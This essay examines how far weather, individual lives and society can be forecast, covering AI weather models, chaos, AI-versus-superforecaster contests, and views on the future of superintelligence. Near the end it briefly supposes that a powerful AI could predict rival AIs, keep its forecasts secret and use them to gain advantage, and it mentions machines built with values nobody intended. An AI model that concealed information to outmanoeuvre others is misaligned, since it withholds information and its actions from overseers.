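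In 2025 ECMWF began running AI models every day alongside its physics-based system. The AI models were trained on weather records going back to 1979 and don't solve the equations of physics. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), their forecasts beat the physics-based ones on most measures, use up to 1,000 times less energy, and typically have errors 5–15% smaller in the medium range. If errors double every two days, a forecast with 10% less error takes about seven hours longer to reach a given error, which is a small gain compared with the reduction in computing.

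The AI weather models still depend on measurements. ECMWF collects 800 million observations a day, and its physics-based system combines 60 million of them into the starting state that the AI models use. The physics-based system also uses a finer grid, with boxes about 9 km wide, compared with 31 km for the AI models.

Forecasters of a society can't expect the same progress from computing power alone. Air obeys the same physics as it did in 1979, so old records are still good training data, but people's behaviour changes, partly in response to forecasts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine to an area once the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a threshold. The aid doesn't affect the weather, but it could make a forecast of the death toll wrong.

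### The two-week limit

According to the horizon formula, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if they measured accurately enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is less predictable than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

Palmer explains this with a forecaster who has perfect observations and can predict storms seven days ahead. The only errors come from treating the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes leaves errors only in smaller eddies, but if these grow twice as fast, the forecaster gains three and a half days instead of seven. Halving the boxes again adds half as much again, and so on:

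7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

Halving both the time between steps and the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes about 16 times as much computing. Ten halvings would take about a trillion times as much, and the horizon would still be ten minutes short of 14 days.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig looked for this limit by running a physics-based model from several nearly identical starting states and measuring how long the results took to drift apart. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, reducing them lengthened the horizon steadily. Below about a tenth of that size, each further reduction helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the most detailed simulation, the energy of tiny wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first twelve hours, mostly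 where there was rain or thunderstorms.

None of the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced this behaviour properly. With some, better measurements appeared to extend forecasts without limit. Others showed a limit, but only because of numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig think the cause is the training data, which contain errors as large as today's measurement errors and so can't show how errors much smaller than that grow. An AI model can therefore forecast the weather well but be a poor guide to how far ahead it can be forecast.

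Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, take the opposite view. They used GraphCast, one of these AI models, to produce forecasts for 2020 after the fact. For each starting date, they repeatedly adjusted the initial state to bring the forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and when they made the adjustments over longer periods, the forecasts kept some detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so they conclude that large weather patterns may be predictable for over a month.

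Forecasters cannot make these adjustments in time, because doing so requires knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, and the error in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. For now, the two-week limit looks like the better estimate for day-to-day weather, but it is less certain for the largest patterns.

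Coarse forecasts can reach much further ahead. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts predicted well how the Pacific would cool in 2024 after a warm El Niño period. Those forecasts could not have predicted whether a particular afternoon three months later would be dry.

### Predicting individual lives

Meteorologists have well-tested equations and hundreds of millions of measurements a day, but forecasters of people's lives have neither. Matthew Salganik, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, helped to organise the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well forecasters could predict life outcomes without either. He and more than a hundred co-authors published the results in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

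The data came from a study that followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was nine. They also revealed six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

The organisers scored predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The best score for each outcome was low:

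| Outcome when the child was 15 | Best *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| Child's school grades | about 0.2 |
| Family's material hardship | about 0.2 |
| Child's perseverance, or "grit" | about 0.05 |
| Eviction from the home | about 0.05 |
| Caregiver losing a job | about 0.05 |
| Caregiver taking part in job training | about 0.05 |

Even the higher scores are only a small improvement over predicting the average for everyone. An *R*² of 0.2 cuts the typical error by about 11% (1 − √0.8), and an *R*² of 0.05 cuts it by less than 3%.

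The best entries were also only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the main problem was not a poor choice of method. More families might have helped, because 4,242 is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact.

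Ian Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families in depth to investigate why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The causes they identified included events after the data ended, facts that the survey had missed or measured badly, and too few examples to learn from. For instance, data that stop when a child is nine can't include a parent's death three years later, and a survey with no questions about neighbours can miss one who already helps the child with homework.

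National registers have much larger samples. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on the health and employment records of about six million people in Denmark. The model treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

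Even a good model of this kind doesn't make an individual death predictable. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people will die, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those who die and 80% of those who survive. It will flag 16 of the people who die, but also 196 who survive. Only about one in thirteen of the people it flags will die, though an insurer could still find the predictions valuable.

### Unpredictable from what information?

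In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to concluding from such results that life outcomes are unpredictable. In their view, an outcome can be unpredictable only from a particular set of information. They point out that researchers are starting to use other sources, such as administrative records and children's essays about themselves, some of which allow much better predictions.

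Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible forecaster with a given set of information. Suppose a pupil's teacher is equally likely to raise or lower the pupil's test score by 2 points, and luck on the day is equally likely to raise or lower it by 1 point. A forecaster who knows neither effect can do no better than predict the average, with an expected squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. Unlimited computing power would leave this irreducible error at 5, but learning who the teacher is would lower it to 1.

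Yan and Rahal divide prediction error into four parts:

- error from inputs that are missing or badly measured
- error from measuring the outcome itself badly
- error from a model that doesn't capture how the inputs produce the outcome
- randomness that no research could remove

Computing power helps mainly with the third part. A larger model can represent more complicated relationships, but it can't detect that a family has a helpful neighbour if nothing in the data depends on the neighbour.

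The amount of randomness also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that asking whether someone will have a child is different from asking when.

They are right that a failed prediction doesn't prove that nobody could have done better, but there is just as little evidence for their suggestion that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict". Even a forecaster who knew everything that existed on the date of the forecast would have some minimum error. No one knows how large that minimum is for a child's grades six years later, and we can't work it out from the Fragile Families results.

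### Superintelligence and omniscience

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some limits would apply to any forecaster. They consider a superintelligence that could have any amount of computing power and memory but is bound by the laws of physics. Quantum uncertainty would leave some error in its measurements even with the best possible instruments. In a chaotic system, that error eventually grows large enough to ruin the forecast.

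Small measurement errors can grow quickly. Suppose that each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its position by five. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. The superintelligence could perhaps predict how often the ball will end up in each part of the machine, but not where it will be after 12 bounces.

Heninger and Johnson add that even these frequencies can be unpredictable if the chaos itself changes over time, or if the system can settle into several different kinds of behaviour. A society may well be such a system. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which they suggest would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson admit that nobody knows whether chaos in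 the brain amplifies uncertainty all the way from atoms to behaviour. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says we can predict some things about people long in advance, and so rejects the strong claim that people are unpredictable in general.

In 2016 Neil Lawrence argued that beyond some point in the future, more computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) accepted that prediction has limits but replied that humans may be far from them. In one forecasting tournament, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The others were clearly not at the limit, and nothing suggests that the best forecasters had reached it.

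Sotala also pointed out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. The behaviour of individuals might likewise become more predictable. Programs could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. But describing someone's present personality is much easier than predicting what they will do in ten years.

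The two arguments are compatible. Heninger and Johnson argue that some tasks have a ceiling, while Sotala argues that there may be a lot of room beneath it. AI Impacts considers it a further question how close humans are to the best possible skill. Sotala later became a little more cautious. The 2016 abstract said that the limits of prediction hardly seem to restrict what AI could do in practice. The revised abstract leaves this out and says only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

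In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter objected that people deal with the weather by building roofs and carrying umbrellas as well as by predicting it. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that work whatever happens. Another argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because it amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. But steering works only if one knows the system precisely and keeps intervening, and in a society many other people are pushing it too.

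### What better sensors could fix

Better sensors and surveys would help most with existing facts that nobody records, such as the neighbour's help with homework. Growth in computing power also produces some of these records, because phones, payment systems and AI agents store much of what people do. This counts against the complexity argument, since the computers that make a society more complex can make it easier to observe.

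Adding sensors helps less when small errors grow exponentially. Halving a random error by averaging requires four times as many measurements. If errors double every two days, extending a forecast by twelve days would require halving the initial error six times, which takes 4,096 times as many measurements.

Measuring people can also change their behaviour, whereas a thermometer barely affects the air around it. A worker whose employer records every keystroke may start typing more, and a company that knows its rivals can see its orders may place misleading ones. In such cases, a new sensor gives forecasters more data but also changes the behaviour it records.

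New sensors can't measure the past. Selz and Craig compare AI weather models to an old method in which forecasters looked for a past day with similar weather and assumed that the same would follow. Lorenz estimated that it would take impractically long for the weather across a whole hemisphere to nearly repeat itself. But AI models can probably learn from similar weather over smaller areas, and a few decades of records contain a great many examples of that. History contains far fewer revolutions than thunderstorms, so a model of society would have fewer examples to learn from, and installing more sensors today wouldn't add any past revolutions to the record.

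Forecasters also need to find out whether they were right. Sotala cites work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters among the professions that perform well and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon see the result, while analysts face a new situation each time and may never learn what happened. Better records could give analysts more feedback, but a forecaster who predicts thirty years ahead still has to wait thirty years for each result.

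Finally, no sensor can record something that doesn't exist yet, which was also Lavoie's point about planners' data. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A forecaster in 1870 couldn't have measured the sex of these children, because none of them had been conceived.

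## How well AI forecasts society so far

Researchers test AI forecasts on near-term events because they can't wait thirty years to score them. They ask AI systems and people the same questions, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia, and compare the answers with what happens. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions up to a year ahead.

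The human standard for forecasting comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that these experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better and called them superforecasters.

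### Scoring elections, wars and economies

The Brier score needs events that either happen or don't, so organisers turn elections, wars and economic figures into yes-or-no questions with a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives the opposition a 70% chance of winning an election, two neighbouring countries a 5% chance of going to war this year, and inflation a 40% chance of being above 3% in December. The opposition wins, the countries stay at peace, and inflation is 3.4%:

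| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the opposition win? | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Will there be a war? | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Will inflation be above 3%? | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |

The average, 0.151, is the forecaster's Brier score. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The score also depends on the questions. If the organisers had asked about ten pairs of peaceful neighbours instead of one, almost everyone would have scored better.

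ForecastBench, a continuing test run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, converts the Brier score into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. The forecaster in the table would score about 61. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty, because its entrants don't all answer the same questions.

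The forecasting website Metaculus scores one forecaster against another by comparing their probabilities. If an event happens, the first forecaster's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the second forecaster's. Equal forecasts score 0, and a bot that gave the event 60% when a person gave it 66% would score about −9.5.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through the research. Metaculus runs some very simple bots of this kind as a baseline. Each bot searches for news, then gives a model the question, the rules for judging it and a summary of the news. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then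 gives a probability, and the bot combines the probabilities from five attempts.

More elaborate systems split up the work. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes one from the company Cassi. It breaks a question into smaller questions, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

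Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would have half as many colds by 2040, a question about a new project to end respiratory infections. Copies of the system researched different parts of the problem, and after five minutes and $8 it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Its explanation was that several unlikely things all had to go right, including a treatment that worked against more than 200 viruses and that people would bother to use for a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check until 2040.

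AI forecasters' main advantage is how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of a skilled human forecaster's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still lists faults, such as overconfidence and trouble opening some web pages.

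### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the site. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each round:

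| Round | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means that their probabilities were almost the same. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 94% of the time.

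These rounds are too small to show which team is better. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring round, which had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Cutting that margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often bigger, so the averages came out close.

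Individually, four professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08 against the professionals.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, Metaculus users gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot from the London company Mantic won it, finishing ahead of all 676 participants, according to Eclibra's *Мantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). Eclibra calls the participants superforecasters, but the Cup is open to beginners too. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

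Luck matters a lot in a contest of this size. Suppose fifty independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly gives each event 70%, while another gives each 60%. The second will have the better Brier score if fewer than 33 of the events happen, which has about a 22% chance. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is probably both good and lucky. Mantic's bot was only fifth on 20 August, when de Neufville recorded the standings, and a different bot was first. Preseen's bot had fallen from third in spring to about fortieth partway through the summer, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were still in it.

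### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how a figure will change, and a program generates them from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026.

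They got there slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer distinguish the best systems from superforecasters statistically. Harford gives these scores for the autumn, to which the equivalent Brier scores are added here:

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
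| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | over 61 | about 0.15 |

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, though, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

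Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made the same objection in *Not So Fast*. Its article *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster warned that with enough entries, one will pass the human score by chance. These criticisms are fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI.

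On market questions, ForecastBench tells entrants the current market price, so a system could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants with the prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price. If all 527 were no better than the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. After allowing for this, Dominus found that none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The best AI systems have therefore caught up with superforecasters but have not shown that they can forecast better than the market, although some developers report that their AIs have made money on prediction markets.

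AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may do worse on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found the systems of the time significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts matter more to governments, which want to know what a policy would do. AI systems have also done less well on questions about AI itself.

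### Is there much room above the best humans?

Bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale where professionals score about 36. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the best AI at about 31, which implied it would catch up in about six months. If the trend continues, AI will soon be well ahead, but forecasting might have a ceiling that people have nearly reached.

In 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that trained humans are already close to the irreducible error.

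The results so far fit the predicted ceiling, but they would also fit steady improvement that had just reached the human level. Bots that stayed level with professionals through 2027 would be much better evidence for a ceiling. The irreducible error depends on a forecaster's information. A system that reads Ethiopian election results in Amharic has a lower irreducible error than a person who can't, so human teams could be close to their own limit while machines still had room to improve.

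Daniel Reeves, another defender of the ceiling, cites a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others. It compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and box-office revenue. The markets' typical error was only 3% lower than the models' for sports and 6% lower for films. If many people betting real money can hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps little more can be known in advance.

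Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is designed to be unpredictable. American football has salary caps and other rules that keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game whose result was obvious. The simple models were also better than they sound. The one for films used the number of screens a film would open on and the number of people who had searched for it online, which was enough to distinguish a blockbuster from a small independent film.

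Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one:

| Method | Typical error in these games |
| --- | --- |
| Knowing only which team is at home | 15.1 points |
| Also knowing each team's recent record | 13.5 points |
| Prediction market | 13.0 points |

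The market's advantage over the second method was under 4%, but that was nearly a third as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were, which seems like a lot. Alexander's argument about films is less convincing. He suggests that a 6% improvement is respectable because the study measured takings on a logarithmic scale. But if the simple model were typically wrong by a factor of 2, a 6% improvement on that scale would still leave the market wrong by a factor of 1.92.

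The study also does not show how accurate a forecaster could be. Markets and simple models had nearly the same accuracy, which could be because both were near the limit or because both lacked the same information.

### Alexander's estimates

Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. To guess how far, he uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, perfect foresight scores 100, and a celebrated team called Samotsvety scores between 40 and 50. He makes three estimates of the score an ideal AI would reach:

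- 56, if its lead over the best humans is as large as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study
- 65, if its lead over Samotsvety is as large as Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals
- 85, if the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players

He then imagines that a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens. On average, the three ideal AIs would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

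These figures sound small, but averages hide how much such an AI would know. Suppose it sorts 200 questions that the market puts at 50% into two groups of 100. It gives 64% to every event in the first group and 36% to every event in the second, and it is calibrated, so 64 and 36 of them happen. Its average forecast for the 100 events that happened is

(64 × 64% + 36 × 36%) / 100 ≈ 54%

An AI that was only four points better on average would therefore have moved every forecast by 14 points. The same reasoning gives a Brier score for each estimate, compared with 0.25 for the market:

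| Average forecast for events that happen | Brier score | Reduction in typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 0.23 | 4% |
| 56% | 0.22 | 6% |
| 62% | 0.19 | 13% |

The last column uses the same kind of measure as the 2010 study. Alexander's two lower estimates are about the size of the gains that Reeves considers small, so he and Reeves disagree more about whether AI can achieve such a gain over today's markets, and how much it would be worth, than about the numbers.

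The higher estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. That score, 50, comes from the team's own website, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers suggested 40. At 40, the team's lead over professionals is 5 points instead of 15. The second estimate then falls from 65 to about 45, and the third, which adds three times that lead, falls from 85 to about 55. Both are below the lowest of the original three estimates.

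The comparison with chess has another weakness. Chess players can see the whole board, so their errors all come from failing to work something out. Forecasters also make errors because they lack facts, and no amount of calculation can remove those errors. Alexander admits that his figures are rough and that he used AI for some of the arithmetic. His argument that some room remains is convincing, but his figures are little help in estimating how much.

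### Is the world getting harder to predict?

AI forecasters have improved as computing power has grown, but this doesn't refute the complexity argument, because contests rank forecasters against each other on the same questions. If society became so unpredictable that every forecaster's errors grew, the bots could still catch up with the professionals, and the table of Metaculus rounds might look the same. ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty has a similar effect, because it is meant to remove changes in difficulty, which are what the complexity argument is about.

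A test of the argument would follow the same types of question for many years and compare the best forecasts of each period with those of a fixed simple model. For example, researchers could take the unemployment rate in thirty countries and use the rule that it will be the same a year later. Because the rule never improves, a rise in its errors would show that unemployment had become harder to predict by that rule. The best forecasters' errors would show whether better methods had made up for it:

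| Simple model's error | Best forecasters' error | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Falls | Forecasting methods have improved |
| Rises | Steady | Better forecasting has only kept pace |
| Rises | Rises | Society is outrunning its forecasters |
| Steady | Steady | Forecasters have stopped improving |

If the complexity argument is right, the result should match the second or third row. Either result could have other causes, such as a pandemic, so researchers would need to compare areas of life that computers have changed a lot with areas they have hardly changed. If currency markets became harder to predict while birth rates didn't, computers would be a more plausible cause. To detect a rise of 0.02 in a typical Brier score, the test would also need roughly 670 independent questions in each period, several times as many as in a Metaculus round.

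Weather forecasters have a record of this kind going back to 1981, but the available figures for society are much weaker. Alexander had an AI repeat the 2010 sports comparison with recent prediction markets. It reported almost the same gap between markets and simple models, even though betting has grown enormously since then. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result. Even if it is right, both kinds of forecast could have improved or worsened together without changing the gap. Sports leagues also work to keep their games uncertain.

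ForecastBench's published scores can't fill the gap either, because they don't seem comparable from one year to the next. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 corresponds to an index of about 71.5, but a year later their index was 68.9, although they had made no new forecasts. The new round of human forecasts will be more useful if the institute publishes unadjusted scores and keeps the question types the same. Even then, the two rounds may not be fully comparable, because superforecasters in 2026 have AI tools they lacked in 2024.

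EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of a much larger archive, about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. This tests calibration, which can stay good while the world becomes harder to predict. Forecasters who once said 90% or 10% and now say 60% or 40% could be perfectly calibrated in both periods, but their Brier score would have worsened from 0.09 to 0.24. Researchers could use such an archive to look for this kind of change if they compared similar questions forecast equally far ahead.

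An experiment could separate the effect of computers from everything else that changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study conditional forecasts, because researchers can replay a saved game many times and change one thing. They could also run one set of games against computer opponents with little computing power and a second set against opponents with a thousand times as much. If a fixed rule predicted city sizes and war outcomes less well in the second set, and a forecaster with a thousand times the computing power couldn't make up the difference, the complexity argument would hold at least in the game.

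## Forecasting the course of advanced AI

Researchers can set how much computing power each player has in a game like Freeciv, but anyone forecasting a real society thirty years ahead also has to predict how fast computing power will grow, how capable AI will become, and what people and machines will do with it.

### Vinge's wall

The best-known claim that nobody can predict what will follow this growth comes from *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The singularity is the point at which people create machines more intelligent than themselves, and those machines then design better ones. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel its effect. They had once set unimaginable futures millions of years away, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close. He thought people would understand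 the minds that exist after the singularity about as well as goldfish understand us.

In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he gave 2005 to 2030 as the likely period for its arrival. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2005 to 2030 forecast may still prove right. A forecaster could predict roughly when AI will transform a society without being able to predict what the society will be like afterwards.

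The economist Robin Hanson was one of several writers who replied to Vinge in 1998. He saw a "fog of possibilities" rather than a wall, and thought it gets gradually thicker with distance, as it always has. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't grasp abstract ideas at all. Since people can, someone could explain to them a good deal about a more capable mind, and a group of people can understand things that none of its members could alone.

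The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as it shows that some futures are more likely than others. The laws of nature rule some futures out however intelligent the machines are. No machine can send a signal faster than light, for example. Complexity theory also shows that no program, given a compact description of an enormous circuit, can always compute the circuit's output quickly. But Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

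Vinge claimed that all forecast horizons end at about the same date, while Hanson thought they would shrink without all ending together. Hanson's view is easier to believe because some things will remain predictable after the singularity. Nobody can now say what firms will sell then, but a signal that follows the Earth's surface from London to Sydney, about 17,000 km, will still take at least 57 milliseconds.

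### One set of values or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a bolder reply in 1998. A superintelligence with lasting goals and enough power would reshape the world to suit them, so a forecaster who knew the goals could predict the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Bostrom suggested that the future might follow one of a few tracks, each set by the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and that events would stay on their track to the end.

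Bostrom saw two difficulties in forecasting the course of advanced AI. The creators might mistakenly build a machine with values nobody intended. And even a forecaster who knew that a machine's goal was, say, to maximize pleasure in the universe might not be able to work out what such a universe would look like.

His argument also depends on one set of values winning. A single system that governed everything would make the future predictable by deciding it. If two systems had different values and each could block the other, the outcome would depend on how they bargained or fought, and it might suit neither. Each would gain by predicting the other, but Wolpert proved that two such computers can't both do so without error. Whenever one gets more computing power, the other has more to predict, so the complexity argument applies again. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing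 systems. If there were, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable, but the players in Foster and Young's theorem are perfectly rational and still mispredict each other.

Power could also end up with a small group. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in the version where people keep control of AI, power passes to ten or more technology leaders and members of the American government, who are too divided to rule as a simple dictatorship. Ten people can form 1,013 alliances of two or more. In so small a group, individual quirks don't cancel out as psychohistory assumes they do in large populations. The future could therefore be harder to forecast if ten people hold power than if millions do, even though concentrating power in a single system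 could make it easier.

### Who is forecasting whom

People who call the future of AI unpredictable may mean that people today can't forecast a society with advanced AI, that such a society couldn't forecast itself, or that one AI couldn't forecast the others. Some of these claims could be true and others false.

Today's forecasters lack the discoveries that a future society will have made, which is Popper's point about knowledge, and they also lack its computers. Suppose the future society will have a thousand times today's computing power. In the earlier model of the complexity argument, if β is 1, forecasting that society with today's machines is a thousand times harder than forecasting today's society. If β is close to zero, as it probably is for the number of seventy-year-olds, the extra computing power makes forecasting almost no harder.

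A society with advanced AI would have those discoveries and computers, but it would be part of what it was forecasting. It could not simulate all its own computing faster than real time, though it might make excellent coarse forecasts. Nobody in 1800 could have forecast Britain's electricity use in 2020, yet grid operators now forecast the next day's demand well. Even if AI forecasters far surpass the best humans, some doubt about them will remain, because people have tested them mostly on elections, wars and similar questions. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is much less evidence about how they handle slow changes to a whole society, or truly strange events.

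Whether one AI can forecast others depends on their relative computing power and how much it knows about their programs. A system with far more computing power than its rivals, and a copy of their programs, might predict them well while they could not predict it. It might then keep its forecasts secret and use them to beat its rivals, in which case society would remain as unpredictable as before to everyone else.

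### How forecasts of AI progress have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. They include four about how well AI would do on standard tests and competitions, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

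| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster AI progress in general would have raised all four scores, so the superforecasters' errors in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000.

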